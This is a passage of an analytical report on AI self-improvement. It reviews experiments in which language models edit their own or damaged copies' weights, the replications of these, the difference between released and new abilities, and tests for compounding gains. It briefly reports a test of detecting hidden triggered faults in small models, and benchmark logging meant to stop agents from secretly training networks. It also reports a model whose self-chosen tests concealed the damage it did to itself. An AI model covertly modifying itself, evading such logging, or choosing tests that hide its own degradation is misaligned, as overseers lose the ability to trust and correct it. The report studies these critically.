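A failed session on a healthy model is hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing in its weights to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested the model on a copy they had damaged. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the originals, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. Noise with 20 or 60 times the original spread had hardly affected accuracy. The undamaged model did the editing, and the researchers told it only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

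After several failed attempts, the model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model then capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 others.

The copy then solved 33.0% of held-out maths problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. It also recovered about 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image questions, although the model had tested its repair only on text. When the researchers applied the cap only to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the maths problems. So the model had found the fault, but its 19 other changes made the copy considerably worse at maths.

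The repair shows that a model can find a fault in weights like its own and write values that work. But this fault was unusually easy to find, since a short script that listed extreme values would have pointed to the same matrix. The copy also regained only part of what it had lost, so by AI Impacts' method that would be a recovery rather than a jump.

### How the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None of these models improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

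The smallest model never made an edit. About 90% of its code failed, and at one point it wrote that it was a text model without actual weights to change. The model with 4 billion weights made edits and tested them 17 times. The edited version solved no problems in any test, yet the model kept adding changes until they covered 240 blocks of weights. It undid them all at the end.

The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so its tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy on problems it could solve. It then submitted an edit that lowered its held-out score from 47.5% to zero. A self-modifying system that picks its own tests can therefore destroy its abilities without detecting the damage.

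The researchers conclude that self-editing emerges with scale. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they report only one complete session for each smaller model on its own weights. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, even the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit. It succeeded after the researchers lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which left time for 15 paired tests instead of five, but they did not test the smaller models at that lower limit. The repair task supports the conclusion better because only the largest model succeeded under the shared limit, though the researchers again ran only one session per size.

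### Edits that build on earlier edits

Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, does let edits accumulate. It merges the best edit into the weights, and the merged model writes the next one. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, and 14,738 maths problems. They reserved 500 of these for deciding whether to keep an edit (the gate) and another 500 as a test set that the system never uses.

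In each generation, the current model answers 500 fresh problems four times each and studies its mistakes. The model then writes eight candidate edits, each in a separate session. The system tests every candidate on the gate problems, with four answers per problem, and merges the best one if it scores higher than the current model by any margin. No session can read the gate problems, but later sessions can see how earlier candidates scored.

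| Generation | Gate score | Gain in points | Extra right answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | | |
| 1 | 75.15% | +1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | +0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | +0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | +0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 0 |

The third generation's gain is two answers in 2,000, which is no evidence of improvement. The fifth generation gained nothing, so the system followed its rule and merged nothing, and the final model is the one from generation 4. Only three of the four generations after the first found a further improvement, although Zhang and Li write that all of them did.

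The selection rule makes even the other gains doubtful. Suppose none of the eight candidates in a generation is an improvement, so that nine equally good models take the same noisy test. The current model will score highest only one time in nine, and the other eight times the system will merge an edit that doesn't help.

Picking the best candidate inflates its score, as it did with the 50 timetabling edits. If chance typically moves a gate score by half a point, a rough estimate from Fan and colleagues' figures for a test of this size, the inflation averages 0.7 points. The gains in generations 2, 3 and 4 are no larger than that, and only the first generation's gain is clearly above it.

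On the test set, which played no part in the selection, the score rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 29 correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, or from 413 problems to 424.

Zhang and Li report no confidence interval for the test gain, but we can estimate one roughly from Fan and colleagues' result. That result implied a standard error of about 0.6 points for a similar number of problems with twice as many answers each. Zhang and Li's standard error is probably the same or somewhat larger. The test gain is therefore around two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be close to zero.

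The published figures also don't show whether the later edits helped on new problems. Zhang and Li recorded a test score after every generation but published only the first and the last. The whole test gain of 1.45 points could have come from the first edit, which gained 1.20 on the gate. To show that the later edits added to the gain, they would need to publish the scores in between, preferably from several runs of the whole procedure.

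### What the stacked edits cost

In each generation of SELFWRITE, the current model gives 2,000 answers to the fresh problems and 2,000 to the gate problems, and the eight candidates give 2,000 gate answers each. That makes 20,000 graded answers. At the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, five generations produce at most

5 × 20,000 × 16,384 ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 tokens

A model with 27 billion weights needs about 5.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so the total is at most about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. To write the edits, the model may use 160,000 tokens per session, or 6.4 million over all forty sessions, which is about 0.4% of that total.

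If the model was originally trained on ten trillion tokens, SELFWRITE used about 1/18,000 as much compute as that training. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 100,000 times the compute used in the whole SELFWRITE run.

This isn't obviously a good use of compute, though. The same 9 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough for ordinary training on about 550 million tokens, and Zhang and Li do not test what that would have achieved. SELFWRITE avoids gradients, but it still draws on the kind of outside information that training uses. It used 100,000 graded answers, and its sessions could read the solutions to more than 13,000 other problems. Ordinary fine-tuning could have used those solutions too.

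### What other researchers could reproduce

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day replication the day after Takehi and colleagues published. They focused on writing small networks from scratch and working out what a network does from its weights, two skills that weight editing might depend on.

| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Takehi and colleagues | Goworek and colleagues |
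|---|---|---|
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Write a network that plays Asterix | 53 | 66 on average |
| Write a network that plays Seaquest | 53 | 26 |
| Name the game from the weights | Succeeded | 12 right out of 12 |
| Write a network that recognises handwritten digits | No result | 50% on average |
| Edit Qwen to improve its maths | 7.9% to 48.1% | No rerun |

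Astra wrote the game-playing networks in a single reply, without running any code. It did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that the researchers had invented, so it was not reproducing a memorized network. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, Astra could no longer name the games, so it had evidently been reading the weights.

The written networks were ordinary programs expressed as weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original Breakout network are nonzero, and they act as switches that compute where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Two models independently translated the network into Python, and both translations produced the same move in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

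Handwritten digits are harder because no short list of rules describes them. Astra's networks recognised 50% of them on average, compared with 97% for a network of the same design after training. Simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit identified 82% correctly.

Takehi and colleagues had also reported that Astra's Breakout network did far better than a trained one, which scored only 25. Goworek and colleagues think the trained network was a weak baseline, since other researchers have trained networks to score about 679 on a similar version of the game.

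Astra had similar limits when reading weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play three games, and Astra worked out from them where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In another test, it had to identify which of two small language models had a hidden fault without running either. It was right in all 10 attempts when the fault had been there from the start of training, and in 7 of 10 when someone had added it afterwards. It never found the phrase that triggered the fault. Most of these tests had only a few runs, and models from the same families that the researchers were testing wrote most of the code.

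The size of the network also matters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The Qwen model that Astra edited is more than 200,000 times larger than the 3,457-weight networks, and Astra used Python and many trial runs to edit it.

### Understanding or searching

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested how well a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights. The model had no tools and could not run the networks. It did some of the arithmetic very well. For example, it correctly worked out from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps.

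Its descriptions of what the networks did were much less reliable. It named CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, for networks that had trained on it, but also for three networks that recognised fast food. It described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs.

In the most informative test, Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs. The model still identified four of the ten outputs as belonging together, but it labeled them using the usual order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong. Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with its memory of famous datasets. Most of his results come from single runs, and he did not test editing or Astra.

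Ahmed also notes that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding, and the editing experiments allowed many trials. Astra had 50 rounds of trials, Fan and colleagues' model ran up to 15 paired tests in a session, and SELFWRITE scored 40 candidates if every session produced a valid one. An edit found by trial and error still works, but a model with hundreds of weight matrices has far too many possible edits to try blindly. How well a model can read its weights therefore probably limits how much self-editing can achieve.

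Both self-editing experiments are only weeks old, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have published a replication of either. The nearest independent evidence is *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which tested five models as agents on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks. The agents had strict limits on how often they could run a network, and the software recorded every run so that they could not secretly train it.

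The score for each task runs from 0 to 1. It starts from how much the target skill improved and falls if other abilities got worse. A 10% loss in those abilities cuts the score by a fifth. Large edits and heavy compute use reduce it slightly.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 at writing networks from scratch and 0.74 at reading them, but only 0.40 at repairing them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did better at all three, with 0.86, 0.93 and 0.57. However, it skipped the four repair tasks that involved reasoning loops, the fault that Astra had fixed in Qwen. No model came close to matching a gradient-based repair of a language model. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at judging whether an edit was possible.

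These scores are lower bounds, because any run the software flagged as suspicious counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet done so. This affected 11 of Opus's 77 runs. Marasini and colleagues also used only one random seed and one or two attempts per task, so small differences between models mean little. The gap in scores between writing small networks and repairing language models is much larger, and it fits the Turing Institute's finding that models do best when they can work from a clear set of rules.

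## Tell a released ability from a new one

A weight edit can raise a model's score steeply without making the model any better at reasoning. In the self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues, an answer counts as right only if the model finishes thinking before it runs out of tokens and the result is correct. Accuracy is therefore a product of two shares:

accuracy = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are right

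On its practice problems, the model ran out of tokens in 80.5% of its answers and was right in 96% of those it finished, so its accuracy was about 19% (0.195 × 0.96). If an edit halved the share of cut-off answers, the model would finish just under 60% of its answers. If the newly finished answers were right as often as the others, accuracy would triple to about 57%, even though the model reasoned no better than before.

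Raising the token limit can have much the same effect as an edit. With 16,384 tokens per answer instead of 4,096, the unedited model solved 57.2% of the held-out problems, which came from the same collection. The model could already solve many of these problems, and an edit that helps it finish sooner releases that ability.

The distinction affects how far self-modification could go. If a change only releases existing abilities, the most it can gain is the gap between the model's usual performance and the best it can already do. That gap may be large enough to produce a jump, but once it is closed, further gains require a process that creates new abilities, which isn't bound by the same limit.

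### What the maths edits released

Curtis Pyke made this criticism of GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model. According to Goworek and colleagues' summary of his analysis, the gain comes from stopping the model from looping, not from better maths.

Measurements in Syed's *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) mostly support Pyke. The small model has a setting that turns off its long reasoning. With reasoning off, the unedited model solved 41.0% of the same competition problems. On school maths, it scored 55.5% with reasoning off and 13.6% when it reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens. Most of the ability that the edit seemed to add was therefore already available by changing this setting.

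Syed also made edits of his own by ordinary training, using only answers the model itself had got right. Training just 140 of the model's 873 million weights raised its score at the 4,096-token limit from 15.4% to 39.0%. The choice of weights mattered when only a few were trained. Training 1,398 weights picked at random barely changed the score, but training 139,750 random weights, slightly more than Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. So it isn't very remarkable that an edit of that size can stop the loops.

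He then worked out what a small edit of this kind does. Many networks add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, to the output of each layer. This model has no biases, but a few of its internal signals hardly vary from one token to the next, so changing the weights they pass through has the same effect as adding a bias. For example, if a signal always has a value near 2 and training changes its weights by (0.1, −0.3), the layer's output shifts by about (0.2, −0.6) at every token.

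To confirm this, Syed left the weights alone and added three fixed lists of numbers to the outputs of the first three layers. The model then solved 45.8% of 96 problems, compared with 11.5% unaided and 42.7% with the trained edit that the lists imitated. Because the lists are the same for every token of every problem, they can't contain the solution to any particular problem and can only push the model towards using abilities it already has.

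Astra's edit is harder to dismiss because it acts in the middle of the network and its effect depends on the input. It multiplied a pattern by −5 in the signals it changed, which reversed and amplified the pattern, whereas Fan and colleagues' model usually shrank one. For example, if the pattern lay along the first number, an output of (3, 4) would become (−15, 4). Syed tested the published weights, both alone and combined with his own edits, using Astra's limit of 32,768 tokens.

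| Edit | Answers finished | Finished answers that are right | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, with 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus a larger one of Syed's at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

The first two rows show that the calculation for Fan and colleagues' model was too generous. An edit that makes the model finish more answers can also make it stop before it has solved the problem. The problems that take it longest are also probably the hardest, so newly finished answers will usually be right less often than the rest.

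The combined edit scored 21 points more than the unedited model with reasoning off, so switching off the loops alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons, while his own makes it stop when it is done. Long reasoning may instead help this model whenever it doesn't loop, which would again be a released ability. Forcing the unedited model to stop and answer after about 11,500 tokens would help to separate the two explanations. Syed's paper is a single-author preprint, and he thinks the trained edits add little reasoning ability.

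Repairs of this kind should work less well on a model with no such fault, which fits Astra's failure to improve Google's small Gemma model. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»*, the researchers explained the failure by saying that ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes do not come from one local problem that an edit could remove.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, looked for the same pattern across seven subjects. They had Astra edit the small Qwen model and a larger one with nine billion weights, in 16 runs. The best maths edit to the small model changed 1,023 weights and added 29 points on held-out problems. It also added 20 points on a test of university science problems, three more than an edit Astra made specifically for that test. If the science edit had taught the model science, it ought to have beaten the maths edit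 on that test, so the two edits probably fixed a shared fault.

Scores on the tests that depend most on knowledge hardly changed. The small model gained 0.2 points on difficult medical questions and 0.9 on a broad test of general knowledge. The larger model lost about a point on each, though it had plenty of room to improve on the medical questions, where it scored 34.6% before the edit. Its maths score fell from 97.7% to 97.4%, but it had almost no room to improve in maths. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 runs.

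### Finding the edits without a language model

If releasing an ability requires only a repair, a fixed procedure might do it as well as a model that reasons about its own workings. Yao built such a procedure in November 2026, with no language model choosing the edits:

1. It scans the weights for extreme values, runs the network on good and bad examples, and records the hidden states.
2. It finds the place where the good and bad cases differ most.
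3. It builds an edit from a short menu. It can cap extreme weights, remove a direction from a layer's output, rescale signals that have drifted, or calculate new output weights that fit known answers.
4. It tests the network with and without the edit, and restores the old weights if the target skill has not improved enough or other skills have suffered.

In tests where the procedure had to work out which repair was needed, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools.

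For reasoning loops, the procedure compares hidden states from normal reasoning with those from repetitive endings. It then edits the output layer to make the model more likely to stop thinking when it enters the repetitive state. Eight practice answers are enough to build the edit. On a reasoning model with eight billion weights, one edit built from maths problems raised the score on a programming test to 84.2% within a budget of about 1,000 tokens. That was 14.6 points higher than forcing the model to stop with 512 tokens left for its answer. Edits built from other practice answers were less reliable. Only three of five passed the checks, and they averaged 75.4%.

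An edit built from maths can help with programming because it controls when the model stops. But the comparison with language models is weakened because Yao designed the menu after reading Fan and colleagues' paper, and so supplied some of the discoveries that the language model in that paper had to make for itself. The menu includes the cap on extreme weights that the language model used to repair its damaged copy and the time-step bias that the model's best edit changed.

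Yao also proved a limit on what editing one layer can do. A linear layer can only produce weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Suppose the timetabling model should assign chemistry to room 2 and physics to room 5, but both lessons reach a certain layer as the same numbers. That layer will return the same number for both, whatever its weights. The total squared error is smallest when it returns 3.5 each time, which gives 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

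For any set of examples, the smallest squared error that an edit to the layer can achieve is

‖(I − Π)Y*‖²

Y* is the list of outputs we want, and ΠY* is the part of it that the layer can produce by combining its inputs and adding a constant. I is the identity matrix, so (I − Π)Y* is the part the layer can't produce. This is called the frozen-span bound because the earlier layers are frozen, meaning they don't change, and the span is the set of all combinations of the inputs.

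The bound allows an edit to send chemistry and physics to different rooms if they reach the layer as different numbers, even if the network has never treated them differently. The bound also covers only one layer at a time. An edit to an early layer changes what the later ones receive, and Astra edited two layers at once. The bound also rules out little when there are few examples. A layer that receives 1,024 numbers can usually match any outputs we choose for 1,000 examples, though it may then fail on the next one.

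So an ability can be new in behaviour even though the network already had all the ingredients for it. The boldest claim about weight editing so far should be understood this way.

### Putting a new ability in

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits can install new capabilities in trained networks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that calculate new weights for much smaller networks without training them. One network translated commands in SCAN, an artificial language where "walk twice" means taking the walking action two times. During training, the network had seen "jump" only on its own, and it got none of the combined commands with "jump" right.

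The program changed 257 weights, and the network then got 99.8% of those commands right and did as well as before on the old ones. The program moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and connected it to the jumping action. The rest of the network could already handle words like "twice".

The frozen-span bound doesn't rule this out, because the edit changed the numbers that stand for "jump" at the network's input, and so changed what the later layers received. The later layers could already handle the new numbers, and most of the ability was in place before the edit. The missing piece was that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, which came from outside because the program had the language's grammar to work from. Training another copy on commands generated from the same grammar gave nearly the same score, 99.6%, and changed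 152,718 weights.

In a second test, a simulated robot could walk to a named object but never picked anything up. Using eight demonstrations, a program raised its success at picking things up from 0% to 98.4%. Ordinary training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when it left the robot's old skill intact. The program again relied on an existing ability, in this case finding the object.

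An edit to an image-recognition network went further by adding a computation that the network did not perform before. A program measured how visual noise shifts the network's internal signals, found units that were almost idle on clean images, and rewrote six of them to detect the shift and subtract it. This made the network more accurate on noisy images. Li and colleagues used similar programs on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and gained 9 to 18 points on degraded images, after subtracting any loss on clean ones. These gains were larger than those from the best of eight training methods that had the same examples.

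These results are good evidence that an edit can create an ability, at least in networks with fewer than 12 million weights. They are much weaker evidence that a model can create one in itself, because Claude, a far more capable model, designed each edit and had rules, demonstrations or example images to work from. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers copied the finished changes into a separately trained network, but running the same program on that network kept 83% to 110% of the original gain on average. The useful knowledge was in Claude's program, and the numbers it wrote were that knowledge applied to one particular network.

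### Improving by one's own judgement

A model that gets no rules or examples from outside has only its own judgement to learn from. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues accept that such learning cannot create information the model doesn't have. They explain the gains as sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly. The rating can simply be the probability the model assigns to an answer.

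Suppose the timetabling model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time and each of thirty wrong answers 2% of the time. On another problem, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. If training adds no new information but teaches the model always to give its most probable answer, it will get the first problem right every time and the second one wrong every time. Its average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, even though it has become more confident in its wrong answer to the second problem.

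Sharpening also takes compute, because the model must find its good answers before it can learn to prefer them. A model that gives its best answer once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to find it. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of training as doing the search in advance, so that later answers don't need it. They also analyse reinforcement learning that explores deliberately, which can sometimes find good answers in fewer attempts.

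Sharpening alone can raise a model's score substantially. Shao and colleagues, cited by Syed, used reinforcement learning on a maths model with seven billion weights and gave out the rewards at random. Its score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on right answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement in that model must have come from behaviour it had already learned.

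A model's judgement helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Yuda Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), call the difference the generation–verification gap. They measure it by how much better a model's answers become after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own assessment. If the timetabling model gets 40% of its drafts right, and accepts 90% of the right drafts and 30% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted drafts that are right is

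(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 67%

The share of correct drafts is 27 points higher among the drafts the model accepts than among all its drafts. Training on the accepted drafts could raise the model's overall share. If the model accepted 90% of both the correct and the wrong drafts, the share would remain 40%, and the model would gain nothing from its own judgement.

Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grows with the compute used in the original training. They found almost no gap on factual trivia, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date by thinking about it. It could still check whether a timetable puts two lessons in the same room at the same time.

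A model can get around its poor judgement by starting from the answer. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) had a model with seven billion weights invent practice questions about images. The model chose each question and answer first, then created an image to match, so it knew the answer without having to solve the problem. A school could similarly create a timetabling problem with a known solution by deleting some lessons from a finished timetable.

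Across 17 tests, the best version improved scores by an average of 7.2% (relative) and took 55 times as long to run. Rewarding the answers that most of the model's attempts agreed on improved scores by 0.6% and took 75 times as long. Letting the model judge its own answers improved them by 0.9% and took 251 times as long. Kaya and colleagues describe the aim as reorganising "existing latent capabilities", which matches the sharpening view. Their gains in mathematics and science were small, at 1.6%, and nearly all the methods they compared needed far more compute than answering once.

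### How many attempts count

If sharpening only makes good answers more frequent, the original model should be able to find the same answers by trying more times. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine two timetabling problems before and after a round of reinforcement learning.

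| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average for one attempt (pass@1) | 26% | 47.5% |
| Average for 100 attempts (pass@100) | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is clearly better if the district wants one answer. But given a hundred attempts, the old model will almost certainly solve problem A and has an 87% chance of solving problem B, while the trained model can no longer solve B at all. Training made the model more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

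Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The original models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, could extend the range of problems a model solved. That fits the *WeightCode* results, where the new ability also came from a better-informed source.

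The first of two main replies is that allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Answers in the American maths contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to any given question. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also right. On this measure, the trained model kept its lead on contest maths even with many attempts.

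The other reply is that earlier studies stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. But on some maths tests the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

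Both sides may be right about different tasks. Short training on familiar maths mostly makes known methods more reliable, while long training on unfamiliar puzzles can build methods that were too rare to find by sampling. All of this training used an outside check on the answers, and the long run took considerable compute, so none of it would count as improvement without more compute or data.

The dispute also depends on how many failed attempts it takes to show that an ability is absent. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. A model choosing tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would produce a particular 100-token proof about once in 10^518 attempts. A chance that small doesn't mean the model could already prove the theorem.

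A sensible limit on the old model's attempts is the compute that the modification used. The timetabling model's weight edit took ten thousand test drafts, so the old model should get ten thousand attempts across the 100 test problems, or 100 at each. If it solves a problem within those attempts, the edit released an ability that the district could have found with the same compute. If it doesn't, the edit achieved something that sampling could not, and it is reasonable to call the ability new. The old model should also be tried with other settings, a longer token limit and a good prompt, since Syed's comparison shows how much a single setting can matter.

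Researchers have tested few of the published edits this way. Zhang and Li's self-edited model solved eleven more problems than the original at least once in four attempts. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time, so the original model may well have been able to solve the extra problems occasionally.

### What computation can add

Some writers argue from information theory that a closed system cannot gain anything truly new. The mathematical result behind this, the data-processing inequality, is sound:

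I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

W is some fact about the world, X is everything the system has stored, and f is any way of processing it. I(W; X) is the number of bits that X contains about W. Processing can lose some of those bits, but it can't add any. If nothing in the timetabling model's weights or notes indicates whether the chemistry teacher will be ill on Tuesday, rewriting them can't supply that information, which has to come from outside the system.

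This does not extend from facts to skills. The number 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, 83 and 97, so in the mathematical sense, someone who knows the number has all the information about its factors. But they still have to compute the factors before they can use them, which may be impossible in practice for a number with hundreds of digits. The number and its factors are equivalent under the inequality because it doesn't measure the computation needed to get from one to the other.

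*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, May 2026) proves a limit that has the same gap between theory and practice. A system that can revise any part of itself, including the part that makes the revisions, can never decide a question that was not already computable from the resources it started with. Roughly, this is because a fixed program could simulate the whole series of revisions and reach the same answer.

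The theorem sets no limit on time or memory, however. Perfect chess counts as computable because a short program could in principle examine every possible game, even though it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. A beginner's chess program and the best one ever written therefore have the same theoretical reach. People want self-improvement to produce answers sooner and with less computation, and Lu states that his results impose no ceiling on practical improvement.

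His paper is more helpful on how much a system must learn from outside. In one of his models, a hidden rule depends on r independent yes-or-no components, and a teacher answers questions about it. In the worst case, the system needs r answers to be certain of the rule. Revising how it chooses questions may help it avoid asking one whose answer already follows from the others, but can't reduce the number needed in the worst case below r. He gives a case with three components in which three different questions still leave two possible rules, because the first two answers determine the third. In his experiments, revising how questions were chosen helped after conditions changed, but a simpler method that picked the most useful question each time did better and used fewer resources.

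*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tries to define information in a way that accounts for computing limits. Its definition starts with the programs that could describe a body of data within a fixed amount of time, and selects the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program and whatever it can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and represents the structure that a learner with limited time can extract. The unpredictable remainder is called time-bounded entropy.

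On this definition, computation can create useful information. A short program can generate an endless stream of secure random numbers, but a learner with limited time can't discover the program, so the stream is nearly all entropy and contains almost nothing to learn. The rules of chess are also short, yet games between good players are full of patterns that a learner can pick up. Computing such games from the rules turns information that was present only in principle into patterns a network can learn. The definition and these examples don't predict how much a given model will gain, but they show why the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a model learning skills from its own computations.

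DeepMind had demonstrated such learning years earlier with AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018). AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of the game, without any human games to learn from. In each position, it used its network to search hundreds of possible continuations, which gave a better move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner.

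After four hours of self-play, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This ability was new, because the network started with random weights and had no chess skill to release. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a system can bring out only what earlier training put there.

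AlphaZero used more compute as it improved. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. One such processor would have needed about five years. AlphaZero also had a source of information that most tasks lack, because a program could apply the rules to score every game correctly with very little computation. Making timetables is like chess in this respect, since a program can check whether two classes need the same room. But finding out whether pupils learn more under one timetable than another takes a term of teaching.

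## Check whether each round of improvement helps the next

Gains compound when they make a system better at producing further gains. Reports of recursive self-improvement usually show a score rising over several rounds, but a system that never gets better at improving itself can produce the same curve by searching for longer.

Suppose the original timetabling model writes 100 unrelated sets of instructions for itself, and the district always keeps the best set so far. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the kth set has a 1 in k chance of beating all the earlier ones. The expected number of improvements after the first set is then

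1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The district would see its best score rise about four times and never fall, even though the model was no more skilled at its hundredth attempt than at its first.

### Give the old and new versions the same job

A test for compounding has to compare improvers. Let G(A, s, C) be the average gain, on held-out problems, that improver A makes to a starting system s using compute C. If A₀ is the original and A₁ the improved version, compounding requires

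G(A₁, s, C) > G(A₀, s, C)

A fair comparison gives both improvers the same starting system, because a system whose easy faults are already fixed is harder to improve. It also gives them the same compute and several runs each, because one lucky edit can decide a single run. The district could have the original timetabling model and its edited successor each improve an identical copy of the starting system, with 50 trial edits each. If the original typically raises the copy's score from 52 to 54 and the successor raises it from 52 to 57, the successor is the better improver. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether the advantage keeps growing. Even if it does, the remaining problems may get harder just as quickly, and growth models try to work out whether they would.

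It is cheaper to check whether the gains within one run are getting larger, but this can mislead in both directions. Gains tend to shrink as a score nears its maximum, even if the improver is as good as ever. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, allows for this by dividing each gain by the room that was left:

share of headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

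A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it closes half of the remaining gap to 100% rather than a fifth. Gains can also grow because later rounds had more data or compute.

An experiment in *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) shows how a control run can expose this. A model with four billion weights learned to predict what short programs written in Lua would print. In each round, the current model wrote new programs, and the Lua interpreter ran them to supply the right answers. The model then tried to predict each program's output four times, and the programs it got wrong at least once were added to those kept from earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the whole collection. The average score on a new exam of 2,340 questions started at 8.3% and rose to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% over three rounds.

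The training set had meanwhile grown from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Schröder therefore also trained the original model once, on 2,100 programs that it had proposed without help from improved versions. It scored 14.6%, so three-quarters of the gain could be achieved without the improved versions. The remaining 2.1 points were too small a difference to conclude firmly that those versions helped.

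The measured gain also depended on the exam. Schröder's older exam consisted of 889 questions chosen because the original model had failed them. The first round raised the number of right answers on that exam from 12 to between 92 and 131, but it added 0.4 points on the new exam, whose questions were not chosen this way.

### Proof instead of testing

*Gödel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that would not need such tests. Its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formal definition of its goal. Another part of the software, the proof searcher, works through pairs of a program and a proof. When it finds a proof that running the program would rewrite the machine in a way that raises expected utility, the machine makes the change.

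The rewrite can alter any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007) notes that the machine may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that this is best. The proof also has to show that rewriting now beats continuing to look for a better rewrite, so the machine won't make a small improvement that blocks a larger one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, though the guarantee depends on how good the axioms and the utility function are.

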